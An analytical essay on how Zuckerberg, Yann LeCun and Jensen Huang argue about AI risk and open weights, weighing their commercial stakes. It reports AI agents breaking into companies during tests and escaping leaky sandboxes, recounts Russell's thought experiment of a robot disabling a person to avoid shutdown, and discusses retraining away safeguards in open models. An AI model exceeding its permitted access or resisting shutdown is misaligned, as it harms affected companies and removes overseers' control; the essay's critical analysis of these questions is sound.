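Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The essay didn't mention the hack, which Meta disclosed had happened during a test. It did mention the attack on Hugging Face, as an example of defenders using open models to repair the damage. That is a fair point in favour of open models, but an AI breaking into a company during its developer's own test is an obvious reason to be careful about releasing the weights.

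In mid-September, after Amodei had called for slower development, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry had no need to slow down. The two positions are compatible if each company can judge for itself when to wait. Delay costs a company money, so it counts in Zuckerberg's favour. It would count for more if outsiders could check the reason, because safety is a more flattering explanation for a late product than most.

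An industry-wide slowdown would have come at a bad time for Meta, which was about to catch up with its competitors. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored the strongest version at 56 on its index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* reported that he told the Financial Times AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails". In August, however, he had described a self-improving system, and it is hard to see which normal guardrail would contain it.

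Meta did not publish Muse Wonder's weights. Developers pay $4 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the standard version and $20 for every million it produces. A business that sent 10 billion tokens a month and received 2 billion would pay $80,000 a month. If Meta published the weights, any cloud company could offer the same model more cheaply, because it would have no training costs to recover. Meta did not face the risk of losing such sales in 2024, because it had none.

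Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company said it had given the model additional safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that, according to Wang, Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. In 2024 Meta had opened its most advanced technology with Llama 3.1.

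### Revenue or capability

| Date | Release | Meta on risk | Meta's business | Its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, open | Open models are safer | No sales of access | Close to the best |
| July 2025 | None | Superintelligence requires care about open release | Rebuilding after Llama 4 | Well behind |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, closed | Safety is a reason to keep the weights | Private trial with partners | Much better, still behind |
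| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, open | Concentrated power is the main danger | Selling access to Muse Spark | Stronger again |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, closed; Muse Spark Open, open | The best models stay closed for security and performance | API sales and subscriptions up to $200 a month | Near the top |

If growing capability had driven Meta's caution, it should have grown as the models improved. In April 2024, when Meta's models were close to the best, Zuckerberg said the company might keep some closed. He gave that warning much more prominence in a July 2025 memo, when its models were well behind. The memo was about future systems, so it may have been foresight. His position in August 2026 is harder to explain as foresight, because he spoke most warmly of openness when Meta's models were stronger than ever and one of them had just broken into another company.

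Revenue explains the timing better. Meta gave away its best model when it didn't sell access to its models, became more careful while it rebuilt, and now gives away small or older models while it charges for the best. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the licence for Muse Spark Open requires any business with revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, a condition that the Chinese company DeepSeek doesn't impose. The clause wouldn't stop a terrorist from using the model, so it can only be there to protect sales.

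But the October releases would also make sense for a company that cared only about safety. Once other developers have published comparable weights, releasing another open model adds less danger, and the model also fetches a lower price. Either safety or profit would therefore be a reason to hold back the newest model and release an older one. European law didn't reward Meta for being more open than this, because the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

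The best way to separate the motives would be to test the April and October versions of Muse Spark after deliberately training away their safeguards, as a malicious user would. If the April weights passed Meta's thresholds, safety doesn't explain why the company withheld them. If they failed, and the October version's additional training held up under the same test, Meta's caution was real and it used the delay well. If both failed, Meta's thresholds for open release are too low. Internal messages from before April would also help, especially any about how an open release would affect API sales.

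Zuckerberg's view is probably a mixture of conviction and commercial interest. He has made the balance-of-power argument consistently since 2024 and seems to believe it, though it already suited Meta's business then. His exceptions to it have followed changes in Meta's business more closely than changes in the danger. He also treats the danger as serious enough for Meta to withhold its weights, but not serious enough for a government to delay a release by a month, which leaves the decision with the company.

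In the August essay, Zuckerberg promised to share that decision with Meta's board, which would approve safety criteria and check each release against them. Andreessen sits on that board, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. The arrangement would mean more if Meta published the criteria before a model was ready, because outsiders could then see whether it ever withheld a model it had no plans to sell, or released the weights of one that was selling well.

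## Yann LeCun's arguments, at Meta and after

Zuckerberg's statements on AI risk have followed Meta's business interests fairly closely, but Yann LeCun has kept the same view since leaving the company. LeCun started Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, later became Meta's chief AI scientist, and left late in 2025 to found his own company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the work on neural networks behind today's AI. He signed Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden, but unlike the investors who sent it, he helped to invent the technology, and he has given much the same reasons for not being alarmed for over ten years. His position is therefore the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks people deny AI risk because of money.

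### From 2013 to 2026

LeCun criticized exaggerated claims about AI before Facebook hired him. In a 2013 post that Gary Marcus quoted in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), LeCun wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors. His earliest remarks about danger, rather than hype, seem to date from just after he took the job, so they can't show what he thought when he had no commercial stake.

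A week after the news of his appointment, LeCun told The Daily Beast that the neural networks anyone could simulate were incredibly small compared to any animal's brain. In February 2014 he said in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014) that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence. But he doubted that progress would keep accelerating, because the start of an S-shaped curve feels just like an exponential one. He added that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions. When Reddit users questioned him the same year, he said AI was still very far from posing an existential risk, but it was a problem "we have to take very seriously", as with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

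LeCun sounded less patient in 2016, when he wrote in a Facebook post that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and put any risk of one decades away. Muehlhauser (2016) answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun still told Quora users that it wasn't impossible, although "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen" (City A.M., *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). By June 2023 he was calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" at a Meta event in Paris (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal much the same in coarser language.

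LeCun's conclusion did not change, but his tone hardened in the years when AI improved most and Meta acquired a strong interest in light regulation. That pattern is awkward for someone who follows the evidence. An innocent explanation is that in 2014 he was answering a polite question about the distant future, while in 2023 he was arguing with people who wanted to stop work on AI.

### Intelligence without ambition

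LeCun made his best-known argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people expect clever machines to seek power because cleverness helped our primate ancestors win it, but that intelligence only supplies the means to a goal. Like Andreessen four years later, they held that AI has no evolved drive to survive, and concluded that it will have whatever goals we set. As evidence that intelligence does not entail a drive to dominate, they pointed out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

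LeCun and Zador were more careful than Andreessen about the limits of this argument. They expected people to use AI as a weapon and could even imagine humans commanding armies of superintelligent robots in a third world war. Zador didn't work for Facebook, so at least one scientist without LeCun's stake found the argument convincing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with an imaginary robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reproduces part of the exchange. Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a probability *p* that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it can press a button that disables the person. The best plan is therefore to press the button, however small *p* is, although nobody gave the robot a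 survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He is right in this example. If the designer adds a penalty *h* for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *h*, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever *h* is larger than *p*. With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. But the designer has to think of adding the penalty. Muehlhauser quotes Russell's more general point that if a system optimises many variables and its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. No designer can list everything people care about, so penalties will leave some of it unprotected.

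LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that engineers could add to its objective when it misbehaved, and that people could attack it physically. He added that a second machine built only to destroy the bad one would win "every time", because specialised machines beat general ones. When he offered this idea in 2016, he labelled it as not really serious. It has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's balance of power, because somebody must build the defender in time, give it enough computing power, and be able to trust it.

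His point about changing the objective is better. He argued that AI would be easier to control than people because engineers can edit a machine's goals directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and, later, time spent in the app. Facebook did correct its objectives, but only after a huge number of people had used the earlier versions. The software that ranked their posts also couldn't anticipate the change or do anything about it, unlike the systems Russell worries about.

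Another possible gap in LeCun's argument is that something like natural selection might give AI selfish traits, because developers copy the models that do well and drop the rest. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, partly supports LeCun. They compare the process to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility, and see grave danger mainly if AI systems start to reproduce and compete without supervision.

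The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no evolved drives. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but Russell had used almost the same words years earlier to warn that with such a system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

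### Language models as a dead end

LeCun also thinks that the systems people fear are not on the way to human-level intelligence. Language models learn mainly by predicting text. He argues that data from cameras and robot sensors is much messier and harder to predict than text, so a machine that only reads will never understand the physical world well. He wants to build "world models", which learn from such data to predict the consequences of an action. He isn't hostile to the method behind language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he recalls having promoted self-supervised learning for many years. Developers use this method, in which a model predicts hidden parts of its data, for most of a language model's training.

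In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun added a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of still being right. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. The formula is correct if the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. But a model can check its work, run its own code and go back when the code fails, and agents that break into a well-defended company have completed a long series of steps.

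LeCun's assessment of language models has wavered. In December 2025 he called the idea of reaching superintelligence by training language models alone complete nonsense that could never work (Agenda Digitale, *AMI Labs*). The following June he said that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, 2026, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*). In July he again described them as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

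At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are very large exceptions, because AI developers build their systems out of software, and mathematics is where it is easiest to tell whether a result is both new and correct. The next month, Anthropic announced that one of its mathematicians had used its model Claude to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. If checking confirms the proof, it goes beyond what people already knew.

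LeCun may still be right about robots and anything else that depends on understanding physical things. But a system doesn't have to match people at everything to do great harm. An agent could attack a power grid's computers without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

His argument is also less reassuring than it seems, because if language models fail, the danger is only postponed until another design succeeds. In 2019 LeCun dismissed the whole dispute because nobody had a design with a visible path to autonomous, reasonably intelligent machines, and he said that until somebody did, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He now raises money by saying that he has such a design, which his company is trying to build. He told the audience in June that its systems would anticipate the outcomes of their actions, plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

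### Jet engines and leaky sandboxes

LeCun said in Seoul that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He expects AI to improve gradually and in many separate fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He expects engineers to notice and fix each fault. He made much the same argument to Russell in 2019, when he conceded that early jetliners had lost their wings and that AI developers would make mistakes too.

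Most technology has become safe this way, and LeCun is right that nobody can design every safeguard for a machine that doesn't exist yet. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, changed the pressure until it split, and found that the metal had fatigued. They could do this because each crash killed a few dozen people, leaving others to study the wreckage, and because the authorities could keep the other planes on the ground. But a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate it.

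Aviation is also one of the most strictly regulated industries. LeCun's comparison depends on the words "with proper standards", so it supports compulsory testing more than it supports leaving developers alone. He may not object to that conclusion, since he said while at Facebook that society must regulate AI through broad public consensus, according to Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents with autonomous agents in 2026. He blamed poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (the closed environments in which companies test their agents), and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is probably right about the causes. But in 2016 he had argued that disaster was very unlikely because it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", and he now says that leading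 companies are making such mistakes. His lack of concern is consistent with this only if today's systems are too weak for the mistakes to matter much, as he believes. His safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on his low opinion of what language models can do, and he has already had to make two exceptions to that opinion.

Some of what he told Forlini was only abuse, such as calling Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". He also said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. This is the genetic fallacy again, based on ideology rather than money. He called the warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which counts against the theory that companies warn of doom to sell their products.

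### Guardrails in the architecture

LeCun's most constructive argument is that engineers can build safety into the design. He had an early version of this idea when he joined Facebook. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he said that a robot that learns by itself needs goals and a built-in mechanism to tell it that hurting people is bad. In June 2022 he published a full design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

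A machine of this kind would consider a possible action and use its world model to predict the result. A separate cost module would then score that result for how well it achieved the task and whether it broke any guardrail. The machine would repeat this for many possible actions and carry out the one with the lowest cost. The designers would fix the guardrails, so a user's prompts couldn't override them. That would be an improvement on language models, whose developers train them to refuse dangerous requests but can't rule out that unusual wording will get round the training. LeCun nevertheless said in Seoul that such training can stop language models giving dangerous answers.

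The difficulty is that the cost module has to recognise harm, and part of it would have to learn to do so from examples, as other AI systems do. In an invented example, the machine considers a million plans, 1,000 of which would hurt somebody, and the cost module catches 99% of those, so ten harmful plans get through. If the machine chose at random from the plans that passed, it would pick a harmful one about once in 100,000 times. But it picks the plan that the cost module rates best, and if hurting somebody is a shortcut, that plan may well be one of the ten. The better the machine is at searching, the more reliably it will find the cases that its guardrails miss.

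A machine that searches for the best way to achieve an objective is also much closer to what Russell was describing than a chatbot is. LeCun's design isn't necessarily more dangerous than a language model, because it would at least have an explicit objective that engineers could inspect and test. Since 2019 he has offered the guardrails as a reason why nobody needs to worry, but they are still a research proposal, because no one has built such a system at anything like human level.

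### What he stood to gain

While LeCun worked at Meta, his view of AI risk suited the company, which was giving its models away, and he presumably owned Meta shares. But while Meta was spending billions of dollars on language models, he said publicly that they would not lead to human-level intelligence. If he had only been saying what suited the company, he would have kept that opinion to himself.

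According to Observer, LeCun's new project began inside Meta with Zuckerberg's support, and he left when the company's efforts to catch up with its competitors made conditions less favourable. He is executive chairman of the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which is in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest first funding round by a European start-up. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun's stake isn't public, but each 1% of the company is worth $35 million at that valuation.

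LeCun's company, AMI, would gain enormously if language models proved a dead end, so his opinion of them now calls for much more skepticism than it did when he was at Meta. But he already held that opinion when the 2022 paper came out, more than three years before he had a company to promote. His stake in AMI explains why he sounds so certain better than it explains why he holds the view.

His stake in denying the danger is less clear. AMI plans to sell to factories, hospitals and robot makers, and it would suffer if frightened voters demanded strict rules for all AI. But it would benefit if customers thought language models were unsafe, because it has a supposedly controllable alternative, and LeCun says they aren't unsafe. His view of the danger stayed the same when his stake changed, as one would expect if he were sincere. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because denying the danger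 was convenient at Meta and mostly still is at AMI.

### Hinton and Bengio

The other two winners of the 2018 Turing Award know the technology as well as LeCun does and reached the opposite conclusion. Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small start-up. In early 2023 he decided that AI might surpass people much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he had expected. He left Google that May so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He gave up a senior post, but he was 75, past the usual retirement age, and his warnings brought him more public attention than he had ever had.

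Bengio had less to leave, because he was a professor in Montreal throughout. He gave up his previous research and also his good opinion of it, which may have been harder. "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier", he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He now runs research at LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop trustworthy AI, so he too has an interest in people taking the danger seriously, though it is worth much less than a stake in AMI.

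The comparison with Hinton and Bengio gives only weak support to the charge against LeCun. He has the most money in AI of the three and is the only one who isn't worried, but Hinton changed his mind while Google was paying him. Bengio, who had no such employer, missed the danger for years, and he told CBS that he had been focused on the good side of his work, "like most humans". When he moderated an argument between LeCun and Russell in 2019, he thought it reasonable to expect, though he wasn't sure, that people would learn to give machines the right goals. LeCun has plenty of shares and plenty of pride in his life's work, and it seems that either can blind a researcher to the danger.

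Sfrijan (2026) reported in *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii* that Meta's Alexandr Wang had warned about self-improving AI, which suggests that working at Meta doesn't prevent people from worrying about AI.

The three laureates disagree about the technology as well as the danger. Bengio told CBS that progress towards intelligent machines had exceeded his expectations and that some people were still in denial about it. LeCun thinks the same systems have absorbed a lot of text but don't understand the world. That difference probably explains more of the dispute than their financial interests do, but three people are far too few to prove it, especially since two of them grew more alarmed in the same few months. They also won their prize for making neural networks work, which doesn't make any of them an authority on what happens when machines become more capable than people.

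LeCun's history may have shaped his views on AI risk more than his shares have. He took up neural networks in the 1980s, when most of the field had abandoned them, worked on them in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and turned out to be right. That experience would make anyone slow to give way when colleagues say he is wrong, although Hinton had the same experience and changed his mind.

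## Nvidia and the open-weight letter of 2026

Nvidia, one of the investors in LeCun's company, sells most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and ran it until November 2026. In his last year there, he was probably the most influential person telling governments that AI won't destroy humanity. In July 2026, he used his first post on X to publish a letter in which 25 companies and organisations defended open weights. Unlike Meta, Nvidia earns money whichever developer wins, as long as developers keep buying chips.

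### Why Nvidia wants many customers

In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for 93% of sales. The biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, an increase of 195%. At those growth rates, this second group's share of data-centre sales rose from about 31% to 44% in a year.

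Nvidia needs these smaller customers because the largest ones can afford to look for alternatives. In April 2026 Meta was developing its own chips with Broadcom, and OpenAI had reportedly signed a $20 billion deal with the chip maker Cerebras, as Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* noted. A hospital that wants to run a model in its own building will buy or rent chips instead, and open weights give it a reason to. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so although the weights are free to download, a business needs at least six of the chips to load them.

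Nvidia also has a financial stake in fast AI development. By October it had committed to spend $390 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. If developers agreed to slow down, it would still owe much of that money.

Nvidia also has a smaller stake in export rules. Washington bars the sale of its best chips to China, and Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from new state data centres. Huang said in late 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had gone "from 95% to 0%". Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. The company can evidently prosper without China, but any such sales there would come on top of that forecast. Hypothetical sales of $10 billion a quarter would add about $7.5 billion of gross profit at Nvidia's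 present margin, equal to a tenth of its latest quarterly operating income.

Huang attacks Anthropic's warnings even though Nvidia would benefit from Anthropic's success. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

### Huang on doom and on Dario Amodei

Huang had publicly criticized Amodei before the letter. In Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. He said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. A month earlier, in Taipei, he had called the controls on chip exports to China a failure.

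TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that in December 2025 Huang argued to Trump and Congress against new limits on chip exports and said that state AI laws would "drag this industry into a halt". He wanted a single federal standard, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. The next month he complained about "doomer" warnings, and Tech Times' *Jensen Huang Urges People to Stop Talking About AI's Potential Harms* (2026) noted that some experts found his attitude convenient for Nvidia's finances.

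Huang was milder in March 2026, when asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon. He called the desire to warn people "really terrific" but added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)).

By September Huang had stopped making that distinction. Amodei had just called for slower development, and a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang told CBS News that scaring people was irresponsible and that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* gives the full remark. The summary of Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* omits the date, which broadens his claim to a zero chance of doomsday at any time.

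A few days later, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of disaster. Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science", that such predictions hurt people, for instance by scaring young people away from college, and that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, points out that Hinton calls such figures a "wild guess". Huang is right, then, that the 10% isn't a scientific result, but his own estimate of zero isn't one either. No evidence could change an estimate of zero, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to be "evidence based".

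The charge about track records is too sweeping. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people warning about AI, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 models would reason in written steps and the United States would restrict chip sales to China. Both happened, although he overestimated the problem of AI propaganda. Success in predicting capabilities doesn't show that predictions of doom are correct, and it is too early to check those.

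Huang also questioned the motives of companies that want a slowdown. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he told CBS, apparently meaning liability for harm. This fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because in the spring OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability in return for transparency, and Anthropic opposed it. Huang's complaint is stronger when applied to antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back a product would normally risk breaking that law, so an industry slowdown probably would need legal relief. But Amodei has also asked for compulsory safety tests, which would require a new law.

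Several of Huang's positions are hard to reconcile except by their usefulness to Nvidia. In December 2025 he wanted a federal AI standard, but in September 2026 he wanted no new AI laws. These positions conflict unless he meant a standard that would override state laws without replacing them. He presented state regulation as a threat to national security but argued for selling advanced chips to China, which Washington regards as its main rival. He has suggested that talk of doom brings business to the cybersecurity industry, although the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike was among the first to sign his letter. His tone also hardened in the months after AI agents had broken into real companies, when most of the new evidence went against his view.

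Huang was effective, though. He appeared before ministers at a G20 meeting in early September, where the Trump administration urged other governments to regulate AI lightly and buy American chips, according to Benzinga's *US to Tell G20* (2026). At a White House lunch on 29 September, he helped win the AI laboratories' support for a voluntary safety accord. He and other executives then questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, took this from a Wall Street Journal account that relied on unnamed sources. Huang was also leading a campaign to rename AI "super intelligence". Someone can believe that a technology is superintelligent and perfectly safe, but they would need to explain how people will control it, and the figure "0%" does not explain that.

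### Better chips and enough chips

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026, Huang said that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips "because our chips are better". He also said that the computing power needed to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos was "abundantly available in China", so the United States gained little by refusing to sell. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote that these claims can't both be true.

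A country may have enough chips to train one very good model and still want better ones. But Chinese developers would use better chips to train stronger models or serve more users, which the export controls exist to prevent. Hashim put America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold and its lead in models at about seven months. He also quoted Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

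Huang's better argument is about dependence. If Chinese developers write their software for American chips, the United States keeps some influence over them and its companies earn the money to stay ahead. If the United States cuts them off, China has every reason to build its own chip industry, and other countries may later buy from China. Lee (2026), in *Huang and Khanna*, reports a similar theme from a Stanford event Huang attended that month: American leadership requires strength in every layer of the technology, from energy and hardware to applications. China was already doing some of what he warned of. In late 2025 Webull reported that China had stepped up a push to triple its domestic production of AI chips by 2026. The weakness in Huang's argument is that Beijing wants independence whether or not Nvidia sells, so it could buy the best American chips until its own are good enough and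 then stop.

Hashim accepts that it might be wise to sell China chips no better than the best from Huawei, China's leading chip maker. The dependence argument supports roughly that much, but not selling the most powerful chips, which would earn Nvidia the most.

### A Chinese model and a letter to Washington

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Independent evaluators placed it near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, and the share prices of American AI companies fell. Reports followed that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, accused Moonshot of having "distilled" Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on Fable's answers, and of using restricted Nvidia chips through data centres in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of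 sanctions.

Moonshot had already denied distillation and credited its own design. Several AI researchers doubted that it had had time to distill Fable 5, since Anthropic had made the model public only shortly before K3 was finished. In late July the only support for the accusation was still statements from the White House and Anthropic, whose policy chief called the alleged conduct industrial espionage. If the allegation about the chips is true, it is evidence against Huang's claim that China had enough of its own, though he could reply that the controls hadn't worked.

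Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July 2026. It begins with the economic argument that open weights let a business build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

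On safety, the letter argues that people can breach or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it. It says open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The letter therefore asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". It also asks the government not to treat ordinary distillation as theft, and to pursue unlawful copying through targeted legal measures. The first policy it recommends is more computing power for start-ups and researchers, most of whom would use Nvidia's chips.

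The letter is more careful than the claim Andreessen Horowitz made to governments in 2023, although the firm signed both. It says only that outsiders can examine how open models behave, without claiming that anyone has explained how they work internally. It also acknowledges that open release has risks, which makes it less dismissive than Huang is in interviews.

### The safety claims

Events that summer supported what the letter said about closed models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. Export controls also forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Customers who depended on them had no remedy, though they could have kept working if they had been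 using downloaded weights.

These cases show that closed models can fail their users, but not that open models are safer against misuse, since a developer can also correct a closed model, monitor its use or switch it off. Giving trusted defenders special access can also remedy the refusals, as OpenAI had begun to do in April with a cybersecurity model for vetted security teams.

Safeguards are the weakest part of the letter's case, because anyone with the weights can try to train them away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote that existing defences struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. They instead filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the initial training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if somebody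 supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and K3 has about 400 times as many, so the result may not carry over. Still, the study is a good example of the outside safety research that the letter promises, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that took part in it, later signed the letter.

A developer can also test before release how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The test is sensible, but gpt-oss passed partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, so an open model that matches them might not pass.

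Nobody disputes that open-weight releases are irreversible. Moonshot put K3's full weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, and no American rule could now retrieve the copies. Waiting for "demonstrated harms" before regulating is therefore as poor an approach as waiting for harmful cases, which Zuckerberg proposed.

The marginal risk of an open release depends on what is already available. A Stanford-led policy brief argued in 2023 that there was little evidence of this risk compared with the alarm about it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. Both judgements came when open models were much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on its index, about three points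 below the strongest closed model. The gap then widened again. By late September, on a revised index, K3 scored 44 and the best open model, from Xiaomi, scored about 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

The delay is an average over many tests, so it is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill, but it gives a rough idea of how long defenders have. In April the UK institute found that Mythos was the first model able to break into and take over a whole simulated corporate network without help. If open models lag by four to eight months, one with that ability would arrive between August and December 2026. That may be long enough to secure a lot of software, but not to prepare for a new biological virus.

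### Who signed, and when

Microsoft and Meta were among the 25 original signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amazon's signing date is less clear. On 28 July, ComplexDiscovery counted 77 names and found Amazon missing, while State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), published the same day, listed it as a signatory. Amazon had signed by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 names and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same text and a much longer list of signatories, which does not include Anthropic.

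| Some of the signatories | Main business | What open weights do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Chips and computers | Bring customers who run models themselves |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Renting out computing power | Supply models to host, often without a fee to the developer |
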